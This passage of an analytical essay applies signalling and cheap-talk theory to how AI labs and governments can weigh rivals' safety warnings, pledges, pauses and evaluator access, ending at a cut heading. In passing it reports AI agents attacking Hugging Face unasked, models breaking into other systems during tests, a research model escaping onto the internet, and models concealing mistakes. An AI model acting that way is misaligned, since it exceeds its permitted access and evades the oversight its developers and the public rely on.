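The dividing line keeps falling, in smaller and smaller steps, until it reaches 0.3. There the recipient responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A warner at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each, so it has no preference between the two words. Warners below 0.3 prefer the response to "minor" and those above 0.3 prefer the response to "serious", so no warner gains by using the wrong word.

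By the same reasoning, with more than two messages, each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so *N* different messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The last column of the table gives the share of the recipient's expected loss that the warner's message removes, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges of severity | Responses | Loss removed |
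|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 92% |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, words convey nothing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same problem for an employer who asks job applicants whether they are good workers, since all of them say yes. The result that messages sort the possibilities into ranges does not depend on these numbers. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof but supplied a valid proof of the theorem.

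An alarm-prone source can therefore be more precise when it reassures than when it warns. At a bias of 0.1, "minor" means a severity between 0 and 0.3, while "serious" means anything from 0.3 to 1. Suppose the recipient would take drastic action only if the severity were above 0.7, which has a prior probability of 30%. "Minor" rules this out. "Serious" raises the probability only to 43%, a likelihood ratio of 1.75, because the warner uses the same word for a severity of 0.35 as for one of 0.95.

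The warner loses from this too. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the warner could commit to reporting exact figures and the recipient believed them. A company that often exaggerates might gain from individual exaggerations and still do worse overall than if it could prove its honesty.

There is also a stable outcome in which words convey nothing, however small the bias. If a lab ignores everything its rivals say about safety, the rivals have no reason to choose their words carefully, so the lab is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides do better on average when they use as many distinct messages as the bias allows.

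### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

*The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational decision maker will sometimes prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no cheaper. In the following example, which uses invented rates, a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and will delay the release if the probability rises above 30%. It can consult one of two advisers, who would see the same evidence. The neutral adviser objects if the evidence points towards danger at all. The other wants the release to go ahead and objects only if the evidence of danger is very strong.

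| | Neutral adviser | Adviser who favours release |
|---|---|---|
| Objects if the model is dangerous | 75% | 24% |
| Objects if it is not | 25% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of an objection | 3 | 12 |
| Probability of danger after an objection | 25% | 57% |

The neutral adviser is no use to this lab, which will release the model whatever that adviser says. An objection from the other adviser would change the decision. That adviser misses 76% of dangerous models, so its approval lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 8%. This doesn't matter to the lab, which was going to release the model anyway. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A leader who hears an unexpected objection from an adviser who normally favours a policy learns something about its dangers that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

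A company that wants its competitors' models to look dangerous is biased towards alarm, so it is most informative when it calls one of those models safe. If Anthropic tested a new open-weight model and said the risk was low, a government would have better reason to believe it than if Nvidia said the same.

A lab that reports a failure of its own model also goes against its interest, at least with customers. Suppose a lab would publish such a report in 30% of cases where the failure was real and in 1% where it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 30, enough to raise the probability of a real failure from 10% to 77%. But if the lab expected the report to make its model look powerful, it might publish shaky results more readily. If it published in 10% of cases without a real failure, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise to only 25%.

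The recipient should also judge the reported failure separately from the explanation for it. When a lab says that its model concealed mistakes, the claim might put off its own customers. When it adds that the cause is a training method every lab uses, it spreads the blame and gives its rivals a reason to slow down. A rival can reasonably believe that the failure happened and wait for more evidence about the cause.

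### Experiments on arguing against one's interest

Psychologists have tested whether people give extra weight to such statements. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) presented an interview with a convicted criminal, who argued that the courts should be either stricter or more lenient. Other participants received the same arguments from a respected public official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, about as persuasive as the official. He had no success when he argued for leniency, which would have helped him.

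Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker, in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants learned about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, or with industry. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

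The lawyer's speech was less persuasive when his background or audience could explain his position. When he had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts. Participants thought he was insincere when he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear. A rival lab might likewise suspect that a warner's researchers see danger too easily because they have spent years looking for it.

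These experiments measured persuasion and did not test whether the persuasive speakers were more often right. They show that people follow something like Calvert's reasoning, but the case for following it comes from the theory. Wood also notes that some similar studies did not find the expected effect. In one, Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. Wood also thought that people who strongly disagree with a message might attribute it to bias even when it goes against the speaker's apparent interest. A lab that has built its business on a training method could react this way to any claim that the method is unsafe.

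People can also pretend to have no stake in what they say. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, advertisers stage private conversations between supposed customers, and agencies pay writers to post reviews as delighted members of the public, because people trust those who seem to have nothing to gain from the sale. A company that knows how persuasive an admission can be might admit a failure that does it little harm.

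### Agreement among several warners

A recipient who distrusts one company can ask another, but this helps much more if the second has a different interest. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends cheap talk to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one, because the second has no reason to correct an exaggeration that suits it. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and the decision maker can learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other in a long debate.

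Krishna and Morgan's experts both know the truth, whereas two real labs might each have made mistakes or run different tests. Agreement between labs with the same bias can therefore still add some evidence. Suppose that two competitors' warnings each have the likelihood ratio of 2 from the first section's example, and that the probability of danger is 10% beforehand. If the labs make their errors independently, the warnings have a combined ratio of 4 and raise the probability to 31%, just enough to justify a pause when the threshold is 30%. But if both labs would gain from new barriers to entry, they will tend to issue the same false warnings. If the second lab joins in with 90% of the first lab's true warnings and 80% of its false ones, the combined ratio is only 2.25 and the probability rises to 20%. An objection from the release-favouring adviser would add far more than a second competitor's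 warning, raising the probability to 73% when combined with a single competitor's warning, if the errors were independent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about open-weight models, but their agreement adds only weak support because both companies gain if governments act on the warnings. The July 2026 letter defending open models is better evidence that developers lose control of released weights, because its signatories had no commercial reason to concede this. They did not concede that open models help attackers more than defenders, so governments need other evidence on that question.

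Two sources can also reveal more if the decision has several parts. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when a problem has more than one dimension, a decision maker can generally learn everything from two experts, however large their conflicts of interest, unless their biases point along the same line. The decision maker relies on each expert only for the part of the problem where that expert's bias has no effect.

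Suppose a government must decide how strictly to regulate open models and how much security to require at data centres. A closed lab wants the rules on open models to be too strict, and a data-centre operator wants the security rules to be too lax, but neither has a reason to mislead the government about the other issue. If both understand both problems, the government should ask the lab about data centres and the operator about open models. In practice, each would probably know more about the subject on which it is biased. The method also fails if the lab can influence the rules on open models through what it says about data centres.

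Battaglini's 1999 working paper gives an example from Congress. When the House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmentalists presented a great deal of evidence on health and almost ignored unemployment, while the car industry did the reverse. Both lobbies were biased, yet the House learned a good deal from them, and more than it would have learned from two car manufacturers.

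Even a single warner with a strong bias may be able to make useful comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) point out that an expert with too large an incentive to exaggerate can't credibly say how large one quantity is, but can still credibly say which of two is larger. If a lab wants the government to worry more about both biological weapons and cyberattacks, it can't raise both by ranking them, since moving one up moves the other down. The government may therefore trust the ranking more than the lab's account of how bad either danger is. But it should not trust the ranking if the lab sells a defence against one of them.

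### Where the model is too simple

The recipient in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the warner's bias, but real labs have to guess at their rivals' motives. Suppose a warner is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.2, and uses only the words "minor" and "serious". The unbiased warner says "serious" when the severity is above about 0.41, and the biased one when it is above about 0.21. The recipient cannot tell them apart, so it responds to "serious" from either with about 0.65. An honest warner that has found a severity of 0.95 therefore gets a response that is much too weak, because the recipient suspects it may be exaggerating.

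Disclosing the warner's interests helps with this only up to a point. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, people's advice was sometimes biased even when the listener knew their incentives. Most participants showed some reluctance to lie, which models of pure cheap talk leave out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, adds this reluctance to the model. In his model, senders still inflate their claims, and those with the most serious news use the same top messages, so the strongest alarms remain hard to tell apart.

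The model also assumes that the warner knows the severity. If the warner has only weak evidence, its estimates will cluster around the middle, and the same bias will make its warnings less informative. Suppose the estimates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and the bias is again 0.1. The warner will still say "serious" whenever its estimate is above 0.3, but this is now 90% of the time. The recipient should therefore respond to "serious" with 0.525, compared with 0.5 if there were no warning and 0.65 if the warner knew the severity exactly.

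Knowledge can matter more than neutrality, however. A fully informed competitor with a bias of 0.1 leaves the recipient with a typical error of about 0.18, so an honest outsider whose estimates are typically off by more than that is less useful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader choosing between an adviser who shares the leader's aims and one who knows more but is more biased. Consulting both is not always best, because the aligned adviser's presence can make the more biased one less truthful. If the better-informed adviser becomes biased enough, the leader should consult only the aligned one.

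Competing labs share some interests. A catastrophe could kill the warner's own staff and customers, and even a smaller accident at one lab might bring public anger and strict regulation on the others. If these shared interests cut the warner's bias from 0.1 to 0.05, its words remove 81% of the recipient's expected loss instead of 63%. The shared interest is strongest for dangers that would affect everyone, such as an AI system that nobody can control, and weaker for a flaw that would only embarrass one company.

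A shared fear of catastrophe does not eliminate the bias, because *b* measures any difference between the responses the two sides want, whether commercial or not. Suppose the warner's leaders think a given risk of extinction justifies a year's pause, while the recipient's leaders think it justifies a month of extra testing. The warner then has a reason to exaggerate even if it would make no money from the pause. A recipient should therefore find out how strong a response the warner wants at each level of danger, as well as what it stands to earn.

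## Which costs make a false warning unprofitable?

If a company's rivals do not believe its warning, it can try backing the warning with an expensive act. If it calls a training method dangerous and also stops using it, rivals will probably take the company more seriously than if it only publishes a blog post. Such an act is a *costly signal* if it conveys information because it costs more for a company that does not believe its own warning (here called a false warner) than for an honest one.

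### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals succeed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can help employers find able workers even if students learn nothing useful, because studying is easier for able people and they will put up with it for a salary that would not tempt anyone else. Applied to warnings, the condition is

cost to an honest warner < gain from being believed < cost to a false warner

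Suppose a company gains 10 if its warning is believed, and delaying its own product would cost it 14 in lost sales. If it thinks the danger is real, it also expects the delay to save it 8 in accidents and lawsuits, so its net cost is 6. If it doesn't think the danger is real, it expects no such saving and bears the full 14, which is more than it gains from being believed.

| | Honest warner | False warner |
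|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the delay | 6 | 14 |
| Profit from delaying | 4 | −4 |
| Value of the publicity | 5 | 5 |
| Profit including publicity | 9 | 1 |

Without publicity, only the honest warner delays, and a recipient that sees the delay can conclude that the warner believes its warning. But if the delay brings admiring headlines worth 5 to either type, the false warner's net cost falls to 9, which is less than the gain of 10. Both types then delay, so the recipient learns nothing from the delay.

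A longer delay would fix this. If the costs grow in proportion, a delay 20% longer costs the honest warner 7.2 and the false one 16.8. Subtracting the value of the publicity leaves 2.2 and 11.8, which is enough to deter the false warner. No length would work if the delay cost both types the same and they gained equally from being believed, because any delay that deterred the false warner would deter the honest one too. An expensive act can therefore separate the two only if it costs the false warner more or the honest warner has more to gain, perhaps because it fears the catastrophe itself.

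Costs also don't prevent honest mistakes. A company that wrongly thinks its product is dangerous expects to save the 8 by delaying, so it will delay as readily as a company that is right. In the first section's example, a cost cut the competitor's false-warning rate from 45% to 15%, and honest mistakes could account for all of the remaining 15%. A rival that sees a company take a costly step therefore still has to judge whether that company's researchers are competent.

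### Four ways to pay

Political scientists have studied the same problem in threats of war, because a country that is bluffing can use the same words as one that would carry out its threat. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the size of that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

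| Mechanism | What the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Pays now and cannot recover the money | A lab abandons a half-finished training run |
| Tied-hands costs | Pays later, but only if it breaks its word | A lab publicly promises to pause if a model fails a certain test |
| Installment costs | Commits itself to paying later, whatever happens | A lab agrees to host outside evaluators for five years |
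| Reducible costs | Pays now and recovers some of it by keeping its word | A lab that promises to switch to a safer training method first builds the software for it |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. Packing takes effort, but you would have to do it anyway if you left, so the threat is now easier to carry out.

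Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep is less convincing if the ally suspects that a later government will stop paying.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless it withdrew from disputed territory. The participants also read that the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 for X, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

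| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost. Credibility ratings fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. James Fearon, whose work Quek builds on, had suggested that a small cost might not help because it may reveal that the sender was unwilling to bear a larger one. The exception was reducible costs, where credibility rose with each increase in cost. High installment costs did not make the threat significantly more credible than no cost, perhaps because people doubted that X would keep paying.

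The four costless threats were the same in substance, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording therefore mattered more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments, so comparisons between mechanisms are less reliable than comparisons within one. Participants were also judging an imaginary country, not a competitor they knew. In an earlier experiment by Quek, which used games with incentives, receivers were as likely to give way to a costless threat as to one with a small sunk cost. If rival labs react similarly, a small sacrifice would not make a company's warning more persuasive.

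### The first delay of Claude

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of their cases was Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic trained a first version in 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The study called this a costly signal of restraint and classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost.

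The study judged OpenAI less favorably. OpenAI had published a long system card about GPT-4's dangers and its work to reduce them, which the study also counted as a costly signal. But the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had pushed competitors to rush out their own products, and this overshadowed the card. CSET warns more generally that a sender's signals can contradict one another.

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board at the time. According to The New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise Anthropic, and told colleagues that this was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior figures at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board. She later said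 that he had misled other directors to try to push her out over the paper. The dispute over the paper was one of several between Altman and the board, but his reaction suggests that he expected people to give weight to a director's praise for a competitor.

The delay was probably costly in hindsight. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Anthropic might have won many of them if it had released Claude first. It might also have struggled to serve them, since it was a small company with limited computing power. But the delay's value as a signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it made the decision. Hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 predicted how popular chatbots would become, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did.

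Competitors also couldn't see the signal while Anthropic was sending it. The company explained the delay in March 2023, when it was releasing Claude and had a product to promote. Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that he suspected the delay was the right decision, but that it wasn't clear-cut. By November 2026 he was claiming more broadly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He linked to his post on X about, among other things, the withholding of Mythos Preview. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

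### A withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's best-known promise was an example of tied hands. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic gave up nothing at first, but breaking the pledge would have embarrassed it in front of its customers and staff, many of whom had chosen the company for its caution.

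A third version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic faced much the same problem when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to do something costly is only useful if the company keeps it when it has to bear the cost.

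Suppose a lab gains 10 from a pledge because people believe it, but would lose 14 by breaking it. A false warner would not make the pledge. If other labs then see a company withdraw a similar pledge and lose only 4, they will expect to lose about the same, and false warners would expect to profit from pledging too. Anthropic drew criticism when it withdrew a pledge, but it prospered afterwards. A recipient should therefore put less weight on the next voluntary pledge, even one from a different lab.

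Anthropic at least changed the policy in public, which is better than quietly ignoring it. The new version also requires regular Risk Reports, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. The reports are an installment cost, and outsiders can see whether Anthropic keeps publishing them, but they don't commit the company to stopping anything.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The earlier pledge had written conditions, but the new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so a recipient could never show that they had broken it. A law could bind them more firmly, but California's SB 53 lets a developer revise its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines for breaking the framework are tiny for a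 company of Anthropic's size.

### The pauses of 2026

Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge, both it and OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

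OpenAI's September training pause lasted at most 11 days, because its research model got onto the internet on 20 September and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Rivals have had little evidence to check this claim against, because OpenAI did not sign its agreements with embedded evaluators until November.

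OpenAI has since decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though this is commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and the company calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. A pause of several months might show up in such a record, but an 11-day pause probably wouldn't.

A pause is easier to believe when it follows an incident, but it also reveals less about the company's motives. If a lab discovers that its models can get past its security, continuing might cost it more than pausing, in which case even a lab that cared only about profit would pause. OpenAI's decision to pause is therefore evidence that it thought the problem was serious. It gives a rival much less evidence about whether OpenAI would give up money for safety when nothing had gone wrong.

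Anthropic's next pause is more interesting because Amodei said no incident had caused it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. In future it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended that a law require 60 to 90 days.

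*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a critic of Anthropic, says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The critic also notes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The company delayed a training run that customers could not see. AI projects often run late for ordinary reasons, and a company issuing a false warning could present a late project as caution without giving anything up.

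However, the critic mentions in the same post that Anthropic had already stated in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This makes the delay more believable, because investors can sue a company for a false statement in its prospectus, so Anthropic had more to lose by inventing the delay there than in an essay. For this reason, the critic accepts that something was probably delayed, but also presents the filing as evidence that the November announcement was old news.

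Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of 30 November, but the rise is a poor guide to the cost. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about most of the delay. MSCI was also adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

A better measure of the cost is how far the delay set back Anthropic's research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. In this model, delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic lost only a few days relative to its competitors, and gained better security that it would have needed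 anyway, the delay was closer to a 2 than a 10 on Quek's scale.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was rapidly taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and it decides what counts as such research. An engineer who uses the model to make training more reliable could plausibly be working on safety, capabilities or both. It is also too early to say whether Anthropic will keep to the rule, or whether it will start pretraining in January only if its security is good enough.

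### Letting inspectors in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He thought a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought every lab should act as if its own agents had carried out the July attack.

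His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators permanent "employee-like access", labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then negotiate with China and others. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depend on other people, and if they refuse, Anthropic gives up nothing by having asked. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and that some readers dismissed the essay as a marketing ploy. Others thought it asked for far too little.

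Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he endorsed slowing down without endorsing Amodei's whole plan. Anthropic's own incidents had been less serious, and none had forced it to make its commitment. OpenAI was under more pressure, because its agents had carried out the July attack and its main competitor had just made a popular promise.

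Anthropic has largely done what it said it would. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was starting to receive access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

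These terms took some negotiating. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The other outsiders at Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval.

METR published its first findings from this work on 5 November. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If so, Anthropic let METR see important evidence that it withheld from the public.

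OpenAI's version is weaker. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from announcements by the evaluators and OpenAI.

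Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what Altman promised on 12 September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he is glad that OpenAI chose good evaluators without being forced to. He also noticed that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hasn't fully provided employee-like access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

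### Which acts are hardest to copy?

A company making a false warning can easily copy a sincere company's statement. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Tech Trenches, it sets no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. OpenAI can therefore publish it without changing what it does.

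Support for a law that would also bind the company giving the warning is a little harder to copy. Amodei has backed compulsory outside testing since June 2026, when he argued for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic would have to undergo the tests. But the support costs Anthropic something only if it changes what the legislature does. Suppose a law would cost a company 14, and the company's support raises the chance of the law passing by five percentage points. The expected cost of that support is 0.7, far below a gain of 10 from a false warning, and the law might hurt the company's smaller rivals more.

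A company can also ask for one law in public and a milder one in private. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government halt a model only by going to court over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, since it said soon after the leak that it would revise the part about state laws. A recipient should still judge a company's support for regulation by the text it gives legislators.

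A company giving a false warning finds it harder than an honest one to disclose a failure of its own, because it has to invent a failure or exaggerate a small one. Its engineers would know, and a listed company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. The company could still choose a real failure that sounds frightening but is easy to fix.

A company that issues a false warning loses even more by delaying its own product, but only if the product is ready and customers are waiting for it. A recipient should ask for evidence of the original date, such as a contract or an earlier announcement, and check whether the company kept selling its other products. Anthropic's pretraining delay does badly on both tests, although the prospectus helps. Its delay of the first Claude does better because the model existed and Anthropic had no other product to sell in the meantime.

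Letting inspectors in is the hardest of the five to copy, because only a false warner risks being found out. Suppose any lab that grants access loses 4 in staff time and leaked secrets. An honest warner gains 10 from being believed and comes out 6 ahead. A false warner also gains 10 if the inspectors miss the truth, but if they find it, the lab gains nothing and loses 10 in reputation on top of the 4.

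| Chance that inspectors expose a false warning | Honest warner's profit | False warner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | −6 |
| 30% | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 |

Embedded evaluators mainly look for dangers that a lab has missed or hidden, but if they can read its internal test results, they can also see when a frightening claim is unsupported. Their access deters a false warning only if the chance of exposure is above 30%, and that chance depends on the terms of their access. METR can publicly contest a redaction at Anthropic, which makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing result. A lab that decides which documents its evaluators read and which employees they meet might keep the chance of exposure below 30%, so it could invite them in and still gain from a false warning.

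## Can the recipient check the evidence itself?

Sometimes the recipient can check a warner's evidence itself instead of relying on an inspector. If a company claims that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and publishes the test behind the claim, a rival can run that test on its own models. *Replicable evidence* is evidence published in enough detail for the recipient to repeat the test and get the same result.

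If the recipient can check the evidence itself, the company's motive matters much less. In the first section's example, a competitor's warning had a likelihood ratio of only 2. If the recipient runs the competitor's published test, and the test is as accurate as that example's disinterested tester, a positive result has a ratio of 16, whatever the competitor hoped to gain by publishing it. Motive still affects which tests a company publishes, and a company may search much harder for some results than for others.

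### What missing evidence implies

Economists have also worked out what to infer when a company could publish its evidence and doesn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied senders who can withhold evidence but can't fake it, as did Milgrom and John Roberts in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

Suppose again that a warner knows the severity of a danger on a scale from 0 to 1, but now it wants the strongest response it can get and has proof of the severity that it can freely publish. If no warner published, the recipient would respond to every warning as if the severity were 0.5, the average. Every warner whose danger was above 0.5 would then get a stronger response by publishing. Once they did, the recipient would know that the remaining dangers were below 0.5 and would treat them as 0.25, so warners above 0.25 would publish too. This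 continues until only warners whose danger is close to 0 have nothing to gain from publishing. A recipient who hears a frightening claim without proof should therefore suspect that the proof would show little danger.

A recipient that can check the evidence only needs to know that the warner wants a stronger response. It can then assume the least serious danger that fits the published evidence. With cheap talk, it also needed to know how biased the warner was. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a recipient who does not reason this carefully can still reach the truth if parties with opposed interests compete to inform it, because whoever would lose from a false conclusion can produce the evidence against it. A lab whose product a rival has attacked is well placed to produce such evidence.

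Publishing usually has a downside for the warner, though. A test might reveal trade secrets about how the warner trains its models. If publishing sets the warner back 0.2 on the same scale, a warner with proof of 0.4 gains nothing by publishing, since it would end up with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the same as the average response to a severity between 0 and 0.4. Warners with proof of less than 0.4 therefore don't publish it, and the recipient should respond to an unproven warning with 0.2 instead of 0.

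Some competitors can't publish any of their evidence because the details would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. The recipient often can't tell these competitors from those with weak evidence.

| Share of warners unable to publish | Best response to an unproven warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A recipient should ask whether a responsible company could have published the evidence for this kind of finding. A company that says its models conceal mistakes can usually publish the transcripts without endangering anyone. If it says its model can help design a pathogen, it has a good reason not to publish the details, but it could still show them to a rival's biosecurity staff in private.

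Published evidence can also mislead if the company issuing the warning has selected it. Suppose the company runs 20 different tests on a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result by luck. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64%, and the company could publish only that one. A rival that repeats the test will probably discover the mistake, since the repeat has only a 5% chance of giving a false alarm.

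Repeating a test helps less when the company designed it so that its rivals would fail. The company could try thousands of prompts on a competitor's model and publish the ten that produced the worst behaviour. All ten might produce that behaviour every time they were repeated. The competitor would learn that its model had ten real faults, but customers would not know whether an equally long search would have found twenty in the company's own model.

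### Project Zero

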